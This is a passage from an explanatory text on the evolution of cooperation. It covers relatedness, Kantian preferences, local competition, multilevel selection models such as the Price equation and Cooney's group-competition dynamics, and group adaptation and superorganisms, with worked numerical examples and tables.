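Cooperation can also exceed the level that relatedness alone would produce. In a growing colony, early restraint can make the colony larger and more likely to survive for generations. Frank shows that the evolved level of cooperation is then R(1 + g)/(1 + Rg), where R is relatedness and g measures how strongly present restraint improves later survival. If g is 3, a level that would otherwise be 40% rises to 73%.

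### When some members are more closely related than others

In the calculations so far, every member of a group is equally related to the rest. Madgwick and Wolf (2020), in *Evolution of strategic cooperation*, let individuals adjust their contributions to how common their own genetic variant is in the group. This requires a way to recognise shared genes, but not intelligence, and the paper cites social amoebae that adjust in this way.

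For example, suppose 60% of a group's members have one variant and 40% have another. An individual that contributes a fraction x of its resources has a fitness of (1 − x)(1 + 5X), where X is the group's average contribution. If each variant's contribution maximises its own fitness given the other's contribution, members with the common variant contribute a third of their resources and the others contribute nothing. The contributors' fitness is 1.33 and the free-riders' is 2.

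Madgwick and Wolf call this a paradox, because groups do best when their members are closely related, but the members most closely related to the group often have the lowest fitness in it. The average fitness in the example is 1.6, compared with 1.8 in a group with only one variant, which contributes the group optimum of 40% of its resources.

### Volunteering among relatives

In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, each of five players receives 1 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 0.2. An extra volunteer makes a difference only if its four partners all abstain, which happens with probability q⁴ if everyone abstains with probability q. The volunteer then gains 1, and so does each partner, which by Hamilton's rule adds 4R. At the ESS, these gains equal the cost:

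q⁴ × (1 + 4R) = 0.2.

This is a case of the formula that *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) gives for groups of any size.

| R | Probability of abstaining | Chance that nobody volunteers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.669 | 13.4% | 0.800 |
| 0.125 | 0.604 | 8.1% | 0.840 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 5.6% | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 0.508 | 3.4% | 0.868 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 1.8% | 0.872 |

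Even modest relatedness removes most of the conflict of interest between group members. Half-siblings close nearly four-fifths of the gap between 0.800, the payoff for unrelated members, and 0.872, the payoff of the best shared strategy. Clones have no conflict of interest, but they fall short of the 0.960 they would average with exactly one volunteer because they can't coordinate.

Taking turns would solve this problem. Archetti notes that perfect alternation always gives a higher payoff than independent choices, especially in small groups with low relatedness, but it requires coordination. His examples include Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and take turns watching for predators with little overlap.

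Relatedness (R) raises payoffs more in large groups, where conflict of interest causes nearly all the loss. In a group of 100, the average payoff is 0.800 among unrelated players and 0.983 if R is 0.25, close to the 0.986 that the best shared strategy gives. However, keeping relatedness that high is much harder in a large group.

These results assume that relatives inherit the same probability of volunteering and then act independently. If they inherit a fixed action instead, too much relatedness can lower the average payoff. A group of clones then consists entirely of volunteers, who each earn 0.8, or entirely of abstainers, who earn nothing. Volunteers take over, and the average payoff is 0.8, the same as among unrelated players. In the discounting game with r = 6 and w = 0.5, clones with fixed actions also all contribute. They earn 1.325, less than the average of 1.42 for clones that each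 have an independent 72% chance of contributing.

Clustering can even help free-riders. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* (Patel, Raymond and colleagues, 2019) models bacteria that must produce enough toxin to break through an insect's gut. When cells could adjust how much they made, higher relatedness led to more toxin. But when each cell made either a fixed amount or none, moderate clustering sometimes favoured the non-producers in groups of ten. An additional producer often gained little, because its group either already had more toxin than it needed or still didn't have enough.

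### "Kantian" preferences

Natural selection can act on what individuals want as well as on what they do. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would evolve if people acted on them but reproduced according to their payoffs. In their model, people meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences.

If people meet at random, selfish preferences prevail. If people tend to meet others with the same preferences, evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and a moral goal, which is to do whatever would give the highest payoff if the partner did the same. Alger and Weibull compare this goal to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that we should act only as we could want everyone to act. A person who gives it a weight K maximises

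(1 − K) × (own payoff, given what the partner does) + K × (own payoff if the partner did the same).

The evolutionarily stable weight equals the degree of assortment, so K = R.

To see why, consider a rare mutant that behaves differently from everyone else. With probability R it meets another mutant, which behaves as it does, and otherwise it meets an ordinary member of the population. Its average payoff is therefore the expression above with K = R. If everyone already chooses the behaviour that maximises this expression, no mutant can do better.

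In a two-player linear game with r = 1.6 and c = 1, contributing reduces a player's own payoff by 0.2, but each player gains 0.6 if both contribute. A person with these preferences contributes if 0.6K exceeds 0.2(1 − K), that is, if K is above 0.25. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for R.

Kantian preferences differ from altruism. Suppose a public good gives each of two players 4 if both contribute and nothing otherwise, and contributing reduces a player's payoff by 1. If everyone free-rides, an altruist has no reason to contribute, because contributing alone helps nobody. A partly Kantian person contributes if K is above 0.25. Relatedness (R) above 0.25 likewise lets rare contributors invade, because they meet each other often enough to succeed. Assortment can therefore move a population out of a bad outcome that would be stable in random pairs. Lower relatedness doesn't let rare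 contributors invade, but it reduces the share of the population they must reach before they spread. At R = 0.125, that share is 14%, compared with 25% in random pairs.

Even fully Kantian players, who choose the strategy that would be best if both used it, do not always reach the group optimum. In a two-player volunteer's dilemma, they both volunteer with the probability that is best when shared, and earn 0.81 each on average. A pair with exactly one volunteer would average 0.90, but that outcome requires the players to act differently.

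### When relatives compete with each other

Animals and plants that stay near their birthplace have relatives for neighbours, which seems to favour contributing. But those neighbours also compete for the same food and space. If a contribution helps a relative raise more young, some of the extra young may take places from other relatives.

*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that the two effects can cancel exactly. In the simplest version of the model, the population has many patches, each with room for N breeding females who reproduce asexually. The females on a patch interact, produce young, then die. Some young move to distant patches, and the rest compete with immigrants for the N places.

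The table applies his formula to the running case, in which the five females on each patch play the public goods game. The third column gives the effect of a contribution before local competition, weighting payoffs to relatives by relatedness. The fourth subtracts the effect of losing the relatives that the extra young displace. As in Taylor's model, payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

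| Share of young that disperse | Relatedness between neighbours | Effect before competition | Relatives displaced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0.06 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| 20% | 0.26 | +0.23 | −0.52 | −0.30 |
| 10% | 0.46 | +0.70 | −0.92 | −0.22 |

The net effect of contributing is negative at every rate of dispersal, because the condition for it to spread is r > n, the same as for unrelated players in a large well-mixed population. When 20% of the young disperse, for example, neighbours are slightly more closely related than half-siblings, which seems to favour contributing under Hamilton's rule, but competition more than cancels this advantage. Clustering had no effect on the lattice with pairwise comparison for a similar reason.

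*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still gives the correct condition if relatedness is measured by comparing beneficiaries with their local competitors instead of with the whole population. By this measure, a neighbour counts as a relative only if it is more closely related to the contributor than the other local competitors are.

The cancellation depends on when individuals interact. Taylor points out that contributing spreads more easily if the young play the game just before they disperse. If two mothers on a patch have five young each and all ten play together, selection favours contributing when r exceeds 2, rather than 10. The threshold is lower because the players are related when they play, and many of the extra survivors then leave the patch.

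Local competition can be even more damaging if the amount a group can produce is fixed. Frank (2024) explains in *Natural selection at multiple scales* that restraint then can't raise the group's output, so individuals evolve to compete more strongly no matter how closely related they are.

### A goal with three parts

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, combined Kantian preferences with local competition. They asked whether individuals in a population divided into patches evolve to behave as if pursuing a goal. If selection is weak, they do, and the goal has three parts. The weights on these parts, for two neighbours with relatedness R and local competition of strength a (from 0 to 1), are as follows.

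| Part of the goal | Weight | Effect of contributing when r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | (1 − a)(1 − R) | −0.2 |
| Payoff to each if both did the same | (1 − a)R | +0.6 |
| Own payoff minus the neighbour's | a(1 − R) | −1.0 |

The last part is rivalry. A contributor loses 0.2 while its neighbour gains 0.8, so the contributor falls 1 behind. Without local competition, a is 0 and the goal reduces to Alger and Weibull's.

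In Taylor's life cycle with two females per patch, staying close to home makes neighbours more alike and more competitive to the same degree, so a equals R. The weighted effects then add up to −0.2 × (1 − R²), which is negative unless the neighbours are identical.

The balance changes if adults live longer. Lehmann and colleagues give formulas for a population in which only one adult per patch dies at a time. If 20% of the young disperse, the strength of local competition is 0.47, as in Taylor's life cycle, but relatedness rises from 0.47 to 0.67 because related adults live alongside each other for longer. In the example, selection then favours contributing as long as fewer than a third of the young disperse. At that threshold R is 0.5, twice what Hamilton's rule requires without local competition. Whether limited dispersal helps contributors therefore depends on details of the life cycle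 that relatedness alone does not capture.

The three-part goal doesn't always hold. When selection is strong, relatedness depends on which strategies are succeeding, so the weights are no longer fixed. Lehmann and colleagues found no simple goal that works in every such case. They also gave examples of populations that no mutant could invade, even though their members were not maximising the textbook measure, which is their own fitness plus their neighbours' fitness weighted by relatedness.

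### Where does assortment come from?

Most of these models treat R as fixed, but the population structure that produces it can evolve too. *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) models the number of individuals that found a group as an inherited trait, and finds that this trait becomes associated with social behaviour. Groups with fewer founders tend to be more uniform. For example, R is about 0.5 if two random founders each contribute half the members of a large group.

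Individuals can also choose their partners. This produces assortment only if contributors can find each other and turn free-riders away, because everyone, including free-riders, prefers a contributor as a partner.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies this process in pairs. In the model, matches must be stable, meaning that no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other, and partners can agree on who does what. Wang and Wu then compared how well different preferences did.

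Two kinds of preference could prevail if people could see each other's types. One puts the pair's total payoff first and the person's own payoff second. The other, which the paper calls "parochial efficient", values only partnerships with people of the same type, and seeks the highest total payoff within them. Wanting only the highest total payoff for the pair was not enough, because people with that preference could accept a bad share of it and lose out to more selfish types.

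When people couldn't see each other's types, only the parochial preferences kept their advantage. A person who proposes a new partnership may then attract someone of a different type who breaks the agreement. That risk can keep people with the other kind of preference in a bad match. Parochial people get nothing from a partner of another type, so they lose nothing by proposing a new partnership. In a stable outcome, they match with each other and achieve the highest total payoff.

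Partner choice can bring a pair closer to its optimum than full relatedness can. In the two-player volunteer's dilemma, partners who agree that one of them, chosen at random, will volunteer get an average payoff of 0.90 each, compared with 0.81 for clones who act independently.

The result depends on generous assumptions. Wang and Wu describe their stable outcome as the result of forming partnerships without friction, so players lose no payoff by finding or changing partners. If this reduced each player's payoff by more than 0.09, the advantage over the clones would disappear. The model also covers only pairs. In a larger group, a contributor who leaves because of one free-rider also leaves any other contributors behind.

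## Can competition between groups select the group optimum?

Contributors can gain without choosing their partners if they are concentrated in groups that grow faster than others. Suppose one group of 100 has 90 contributors and another has 10. If a share x of a group contributes, its free-riders multiply by 1 + 4x each generation and its contributors by 0.8 + 4x.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
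|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Contributors one generation later | 396 of 442 | 12 of 138 | 408 of 580 |
| Change in their share | 90% to 89.6% | 10% to 8.7% | 50% to 70.3% |

Contributors' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because group A more than quadruples while group B grows by only 38%. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox, and experiments with bacteria have produced the same reversal.

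### Splitting the change in two

George Price, who helped to recover the meaning of Fisher's theorem, also published an equation that separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, the **Price equation** is

change in the contributors' share = Cov(W, x)/W̄ + average of (W × Δx)/W̄.

Here W is a group's growth factor, W̄ is its average (2.9 in the example), x is the group's share of contributors and Δx is the change in that share. The first term is the covariance between growth and contribution, which is positive if groups with more contributors grow faster. The second is the change within groups, weighted by their growth.

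In the example, the first term is 0.608/2.9, or about +0.210, and the second is −0.018/2.9, or about −0.006. They sum to the rise of 0.203. An explanation that mentions only the first term is incomplete. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013, *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*) complain that microbiologists often explain a cooperative trait by the success of groups that have it and ignore the loss within groups.

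The gain doesn't last if the two groups keep growing. Contributors peak at about 88% of the population after four generations. By then more than 99% of all individuals live in group A, which leaves selection almost no difference between groups to act on. Free-riders keep spreading inside group A, and after about 42 generations contributors are back to 50% and still falling.

Mixing everyone and forming new groups at random doesn't help either. If half the population contributes, random groups of 100 differ so little that the first term is about +0.003 and the second is −0.017. With these growth factors, contributors increase only if

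V/[p(1 − p)] > 0.05,

where p is their share of the population and V is the variance in x between groups. The ratio is 0.64 in the original two groups and 0.01 in random groups of 100. In large groups it is the same as relatedness (R), and the condition is Hamilton's rule with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 0.2, which is why many biologists regard kin selection and modern group selection as equivalent.

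Something must therefore keep recreating the differences between groups. Groups could split unevenly, a few founders could start new groups, or successful groups could replace others.

### A model of selection at two levels

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, study the last possibility, building on a model by Shishi Luo. There are very many groups, each very large. Individuals reproduce within their group according to their own payoffs. Groups also reproduce according to their members' average payoff, and each new copy replaces another group. The model follows f, the density of groups in which a share x contributes:

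∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)D(x)f] + λf[G(x) − Ḡ].

D(x) is how much more a free-rider earns than a contributor in the same group, G(x) is the group's average payoff, and Ḡ is the average of G(x) over all groups. The first term reduces the share of contributors in every group at the rate given by the replicator equation. The second term makes groups with above-average payoffs more common.

The number λ is the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, derives it as the rate of group reproduction relative to individual reproduction, multiplied by the sensitivity of group reproduction to payoff relative to that of individual reproduction. For example, if groups reproduce a tenth as often as individuals, but group reproduction is five times as sensitive to payoff, λ is 0.5.

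The payoffs come from pairwise meetings within the group. A contributor loses c and its partner gains b, and when two contributors meet, each also receives d, which can be negative. In a group with a share x of contributors, setting b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0 gives a free-rider 3x and a contributor 3x − 1. These are the payoffs in the running case (r = 3, c = 1), so G(x) is 2x and D(x) is always 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and every share of contributors from 0 to 100% is equally common among the groups. Selection within groups then reduces the density of groups with 80% contributors at a rate of 0.6, because more groups fall below that share than fall to it from higher shares. Competition between groups increases the density at the same rate, because these groups earn 1.6 and the average is 1. The two effects also cancel at every other share, so the distribution doesn't change. Contributors remain 50%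 of the population indefinitely, even though selection reduces their share within every mixed group.

### How strong must group competition be?

Contributors survive in the long run only if λ exceeds a threshold:

λ* = θ × D(1)/[G(1) − G(0)].

The numerator contains a free-rider's lead in a group of contributors. The denominator is the advantage of a group of contributors over a group of free-riders. Above the threshold, the long-run average payoff is

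G(1) − θ × D(1)/λ,

and below it the average is G(0), the payoff of a group of free-riders.

The exponent θ describes how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. Cooney and colleagues give an example in which the proportion of groups with less than a share y of free-riders is y^θ. If θ is 1, 1% of groups have more than 99% contributors. If θ is 0.5, 10% do, and if θ is 2, 0.01% do. For the game above, the thresholds at these three values of θ are 0.5, 0.25 and 1, respectively.

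We can understand both formulas by tracing groups back in time. In this model, selection within groups only lowers the share of contributors, so a group that still has many contributors after a very long time must descend from groups that had close to 100% contributors for nearly all of that time. Such a line of groups grows at rate λG(1) while it stays near 100%. But the share of free-riders in these groups grows at rate D(1), so a group can stay near 100% contributors for a time t only if its share of free-riders starts below about e^(−D(1)t). The proportion of groups that start this close to 100% is about e^(−θD(1)t).

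Highly cooperative lines therefore grow at a net rate of λG(1) − θD(1), while groups of free-riders grow at λG(0). Contributors survive if the first rate is higher, and the long-run average payoff is that rate divided by λ.

The average level of contribution at the start therefore doesn't matter. If every group starts with 90% contributors, they all eventually have none, whatever λ is. This depends on groups being infinitely large and having no other source of contributors. A finite group can consist entirely of contributors and stay that way until a free-rider arrives by mutation or migration.

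### The shadow of lower-level selection

The model reaches the group optimum only in some games. The table uses θ = 1 and compares the game above with one where d = −1.5, so two contributors who meet earn 0.5 each instead of 2.

| λ | Average payoff when d = 0 | Average payoff when d = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.475 |
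| Limit as λ grows | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Best possible for a group | 2.00 | 0.667 |

In the first game, full contribution is best for the group, and how close the population comes to it depends on the strength of group competition. In the second, a group's average payoff is 2x − 1.5x², which is highest when two-thirds of its members contribute. (The general formula for this share is (b − c)/(−2d). Cooney and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign, which appears in the equivalent formula in Cooney (2019), *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*.) The threshold is 5, ten times as high as in the first game, and the population's average payoff never exceeds 0.5, the payoff of a group in which everyone contributes.

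Cooney and colleagues call this the **shadow of lower-level selection**. It arises because free-riders keep spreading within groups, so a group can't stay at two-thirds contributors. In the long run, such groups can come only from groups with more contributors, and that supply grows only as fast as groups near 100% can reproduce. A line of groups multiplies faster while it passes through the better compositions, but it spends only a limited time there, so it gets a one-off increase in numbers and no increase in its long-run growth rate.

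The same reasoning explains which groups become most common. As the share of contributors in a line of groups falls from 100%, the payoff stays above 0.5 until the share reaches one-third, where the payoff is 0.5 again. The number of groups in the line grows until that point and shrinks after it. As λ increases, nearly all groups end up close to one-third contributors, which is half the optimal share.

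The shadow can remove contributors altogether. If d is −2, a group earns the most, 0.5, with an even mix of contributors and free-riders, but a group of only contributors earns 0, the same as a group of only free-riders. Groups with nearly 100% contributors then have no advantage, and contributors disappear however large λ is. Cooney reported this result in a 2018 paper for games in which an even mix is best.

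The payoff of the all-contributor group seems to cap the average payoff regardless of how groups compete. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, model conflicts between pairs of groups, in which a copy of the winner replaces the loser. A group's chance of reproducing therefore depends on its opponent as well as its own composition. Their simulations and a conjectured formula suggest that the cap still holds, though they don't have a full proof.

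### Do assortment and reciprocity remove the shadow?

*Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020) adds mechanisms that help contributors within groups. In one version, members of the same group who interact have relatedness R. The table applies the formulas to the game with d = −1.5 and θ = 1.

| R | Threshold λ | Average payoff when λ = 10 | Contributors in the best group | Payoff of the best group |
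|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 72% | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 83% | 0.521 |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 100% | 0.500 |

At any given strength of group competition, assortment raises the average payoff, for example from 0.25 to 0.45 at λ = 10. It also closes the gap between the best group's payoff and the most that group competition can achieve, but only by lowering the best group's payoff. A contributor and a free-rider who meet earn 2 between them, while two contributors earn 1 and two free-riders earn nothing, and assortment makes the more productive mixed meetings rarer. Cooney's paper states that the best group's payoff rises with assortment, but the paper's own payoff function gives the fall shown in the table.

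Reciprocity has a similar effect if contributors recognise free-riders and refuse to help them. Once contributors recognise at least half of the free-riders, full contribution becomes best for the group, because mixed pairs often produce nothing. A group of all contributors still earns 0.5. In Cooney's paper, only repeated play with the same partner raises the cap, and Cooney calls that improvement somewhat artificial because it comes mostly from payoffs adding up over more rounds.

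These mechanisms are more useful when full contribution is already best for the group. In Zhang and Perc's simulations with conflicts between groups, contributions stayed near zero without conditional strategies. When conditional strategies were included, contributions first fell below 10% of the maximum, started to recover only after about 20 generations, and settled at about 80%.

Networks within groups can raise the threshold λ. In a game with b = 1.2, c = 1, d = 0 and θ = 1, Cooney and colleagues' formulas give a threshold of 5 if group members meet at random. Under death-birth updating, the threshold is 6.75 if each member has three neighbours and slightly below 5 if each has 20. Without group competition, however, fewer neighbours are always better for contributors under this rule. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) found that when groups compete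 in pairwise conflicts, stronger punishment of free-riders does not always raise the long-run average payoff.

### Lower contributions can give a higher payoff

Cooney and colleagues also ask how much contributors should give. Suppose a player who makes effort e and meets a partner making effort s receives (10 − e)s. If everyone makes the same effort, the best level is 5, which gives each player a payoff of 25. Contributors compete with free-riders who make no effort.

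A larger contribution raises the payoff of a cooperative group, but it also increases the advantage of free-riding within the group. As a result, the effort that gives the highest average payoff approaches the group optimum only as λ grows without limit. When λ and θ are both 1, contributors who make an effort of 5 can't survive, and the average payoff falls to 0. Those who make an effort of 2.5 do survive, with an average payoff of 12.5. If λ is 4, the best effort is 4, which gives an average payoff of 20, compared with 18.75 for an effort of 5.

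The comparison assumes that the contributors' effort is fixed. If effort could evolve in small steps, selection within each group would favour slightly lower effort, so the compromise would last only if something counteracted that selection.

### When selection within groups supports a better outcome

Selection within groups most limits what competition between groups can achieve when free-riders have an advantage in every mixed group. In a stag hunt, by contrast, full contribution is stable within a group that has passed its tipping point. Cooney's 2019 paper shows that any competition between groups, however weak, then leads the whole population to full contribution, provided that some groups start above the tipping point. Alexiou and Cooney obtain the same result for pairwise conflicts between groups. In a stag hunt, the groups that earn the most can also maintain their composition, as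 in Boyd and Richerson's argument about copying between groups.

Selection within groups removes every contributor in the game with d = −1.5, but it can also maintain a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders, as it often does when a good requires a minimum number of contributors. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) simulates such a threshold public good with selection at both levels. Populations evolved stable mixtures, and the free-riders could help a group reach the best total investment by preventing wasteful contributions. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* finds conditions in a two-level model under which cooperators survive in the long run only if free-riders are present.

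### Groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's 2006 model has a finite number of groups, m, which reproduce by splitting. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, who join their parent's group. When a group exceeds its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another of the m groups disappears. Groups with more contributors grow faster, so they reach the maximum size and split more often.

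If splitting is rare, each group becomes all contributors or all free-riders before it splits. A new contributor must first take over its own group, which selection opposes, and its group's descendants must then take over the population, which selection favours. Under weak selection, Traulsen and Nowak found that contributors are favoured overall if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups. Small groups make the first step easier because chance has more influence in them, and having more groups gives the second step more weight. Migration raises the required ratio because it brings free-riders into groups of contributors.

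The rule concerns whether contributors spread. If full contribution is best for the group, the population reaches the optimum when contributors take over. But if a mixture is best, rare splitting can't preserve it, because nearly all groups are uniform at any time. In the game with d = −1.5, a population whose groups rarely split earns either 0 or 0.5 per player almost all the time, and groups with the optimal two-thirds contributors occur only briefly, during the transition between the two.

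Cooney and colleagues analyzed a related model with fixed group sizes, in which payoffs can affect groups and individuals to different degrees. Contributors are more likely than free-riders to take over only if the strength of selection between groups, relative to selection within them, exceeds a threshold. With 20 groups of ten, the threshold is 0.25 if d = 0 and 1.75 if d = −1.5.

### Groups that compete with their neighbours

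Both models let any group replace any other. Real groups compete more with those nearby, and a highly cooperative group may have highly cooperative neighbours. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) shows that this local competition can seriously hinder contributors, because their groups mostly compete with others that are equally hard to beat. The effect is the same as in Taylor's model of relatives competing for space, but with groups in place of individuals.

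Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, found that local competition can instead be essential to cooperation. They arranged 1,000 groups of about 100 members in a ring. Individuals could cooperate at any level from 0 to 1, and free-riders always had an advantage within groups. Each group also played a dilemma with its two neighbours, in which its payoff was 2.5 times the neighbours' average level of cooperation, minus its own level. Cooperating therefore put both the individual and its group at a disadvantage, and cooperation would vanish if any group could meet and replace any other.

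On the ring, the result depended on which group replaced which:

- If a successful group split and replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even without any selection within groups.
- If it replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff, some cooperation survived.
- If a group died and its more successful neighbour split to fill the space, some cooperation also survived, usually at a slightly lower level.

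In the last two cases, cooperation could survive even if the first group was chosen at random, as long as payoffs determined which neighbour was involved. More uneven splitting also helped, because it made the daughter groups differ more, which strengthened selection between groups.

The two papers start from different assumptions. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, cooperation already helps a group compete, and local competition weakens that advantage. In Ispolatov and colleagues' model, much of the benefit goes to neighbouring groups, so cooperative groups do well only if they are next to each other.

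Even then, the population stayed well below its optimum. On a square lattice of 2,500 groups, where each unit of cooperation produced a benefit of 4.5 at a cost of 1, average cooperation was 0.59 with weaker selection within groups and 0.51 with stronger selection. Average payoff is proportional to cooperation in this game, so the population earned 59% and 51% of the maximum payoff, respectively.

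### When groups succeed at each other's expense

A group can also outcompete its neighbours by harming them. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) modelled the evolution of altruism towards members of one's own group and of parochialism, or hostility to outsiders. Both traits lower an individual's payoff. In simulations of conditions that early humans probably faced, they found that neither trait could have evolved alone, but that the two could have evolved together, because hostility led to wars and altruism helped groups win them. The simulations don't establish that this happened, but they show how willingness to contribute to one's group could have spread because of the damage it did to other groups.

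The two-level model can show how this affects welfare. Suppose every player earns 2 if there are no raids. As in the raid described earlier, each raider spends 1 and takes 1.6 from other groups, and the raider's own group shares the 1.6 equally. A raider in a large group gets back almost none of what it takes, so it earns less than members who stay at home. But a group in which everyone raids earns 0.6 more per member than a peaceful group, however common raiding is.

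If the losses fall evenly on all groups, they don't affect which groups do better than average, so raiding spreads as contributing does in a game where full contribution adds 0.6 to each member's payoff. With θ = 1, the threshold λ is 1/0.6, or 1.67. But the population's average payoff drops by 1 for each player who joins, because the 1.6 that a raider takes is only a transfer.

| λ | Share of players who raid | Average payoff in the population |
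|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.17 |
| Limit as λ grows | 100% | 1.00 |

Each group would be worse off if it alone stopped raiding, but every group would be better off if they all stopped. Stronger competition between groups makes players more willing to contribute to their own group's success, and in this game it brings the population closer to its lowest payoff.

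## When does a group evolve as if it were maximising its own success?

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, because selection has shaped its traits to do so. Some describe a bee colony in the same way and call it a **superorganism**. Competition between groups is not enough to justify this description. In the two-level model with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 0.4, groups with more contributors always reproduce faster, but contributors die out because λ is below the threshold of 0.5, and every group ends up earning 0 per member instead of 2.

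**Group selection** occurs in this example because groups differ in success and those differences affect which strategies spread. But it produces no **group adaptation**, meaning a trait that selection has shaped for the good of the group. Sober and Wilson give a similar example, and think it would be absurd to call universal selfishness a group adaptation just because group selection occurred while it evolved.

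A trait that benefits the group isn't necessarily a group adaptation. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, recall Williams's contrast between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. Fast deer make a fast herd, but speed may have evolved only because it saved the individual deer that had it.

### The group as a maximising agent

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out when a group can accurately be described as maximising its own success. They borrowed from economics the idea of an optimisation problem, in which an agent chooses from a set of strategies to maximise some quantity. Here the agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype (its observable traits and behaviour), and the quantity is its expected reproductive success. A group is optimal if no other possible phenotype would give it higher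 expected reproductive success.

They then asked whether gene frequencies change as they would if groups were solving this problem. The table lists the six links they tested and whether each is guaranteed.

| Link between optimisation and selection | Clonal groups | Competition repressed | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
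| 2. If all groups are optimal, selection favours no rare new variant | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. If all groups are equally far from optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all groups are equally far from optimal, selection favours at least one rare new variant | Yes | No | No |
| 5. If groups differ, each gene changes by the covariance between its frequency in a group and the group's relative success | Yes | Yes | No |
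| 6. If no gene is expected to change and selection favours no new variant, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

Public goods games show how the links fail in ordinary groups. In the running example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), every group is optimal if everyone contributes, but a lone free-rider earns 2.4 instead of 2, so free-riding spreads. If everyone free-rides, every group is equally far from its optimum, but a lone contributor earns −0.4 instead of 0 and disappears. If every group has three contributors and two free-riders, all groups do equally well, but free-riding still spreads because free-riders earn 1 more than contributors.

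The links depend on removing selection within groups, so that only differences between groups can change gene frequencies. In a clonal group, members have no genetic differences for selection to act on. In a group with **repression of competition**, members may differ genetically, but all have the same expected success. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives the Portuguese man-of-war as an example of a clonal superorganism, since it looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of genetically identical individuals.

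Even clones reach the optimum only if some genotype can produce it. In the discounting game with r = 6 and w = 0.5, a group does best with three contributors and two free-riders. Clones can achieve this only if their shared genes let them take different roles, as the cells of a body do.

### How repression works

Suppose the five players in the running case pool their payoffs and share them equally. Each contribution adds a net 2 to the pool, so each player's share rises by 0.4. Contributing therefore raises a player's own payoff by 0.4, whereas without pooling it would reduce that payoff by 0.4. In general, the gain is (r − 1)c/n, which is positive whenever r is above 1. This is the same threshold as for clones, although here the players can be unrelated.

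Only expected success has to be equal. If a group of five drew lots to decide which member reproduced, the other four would leave no offspring, but everyone would still do best by making the group as productive as possible.

Genes in the same body are in a similar position. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, and meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes the two copies of a gene as being "in the same boat" until they separate. If an animal has ten offspring, each copy reaches five of them on average. With fair meiosis, a copy that reduced the number of offspring to eight would reach only four, so selection would oppose it. But if that copy got into 90% of the eggs or sperm, it would reach 7.2 offspring on average and could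 spread.

Worker policing has a similar effect in insect colonies. In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so workers in many species can have sons without mating. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes how other workers prevent this by removing worker-laid eggs or attacking workers whose ovaries are developing. If policing is complete, a worker can pass on its genes only by helping the queen reproduce.

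Gardner and Grafen consider repression almost complete in honeybees, so most of their colony-level traits can be understood as serving the colony's success. In other species it is far from complete. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* estimates that workers produce about 85% of the males.

Repression doesn't guarantee the group optimum, because an improvement may require several members to change at once. In the earlier three-player game, everyone receives 4 if all three contribute, and each contributor loses 1. Even if the players pool their payoffs, a lone contributor among free-riders makes its group worse off. Pooling lowers the tipping point from 50% to 29% contributors, but a population that starts with almost none stays at a payoff of 0 per player instead of reaching 3. Clonal groups don't have this problem, because when a mutant contributor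 founds a group, all three members contribute.

### Is the requirement too strict?

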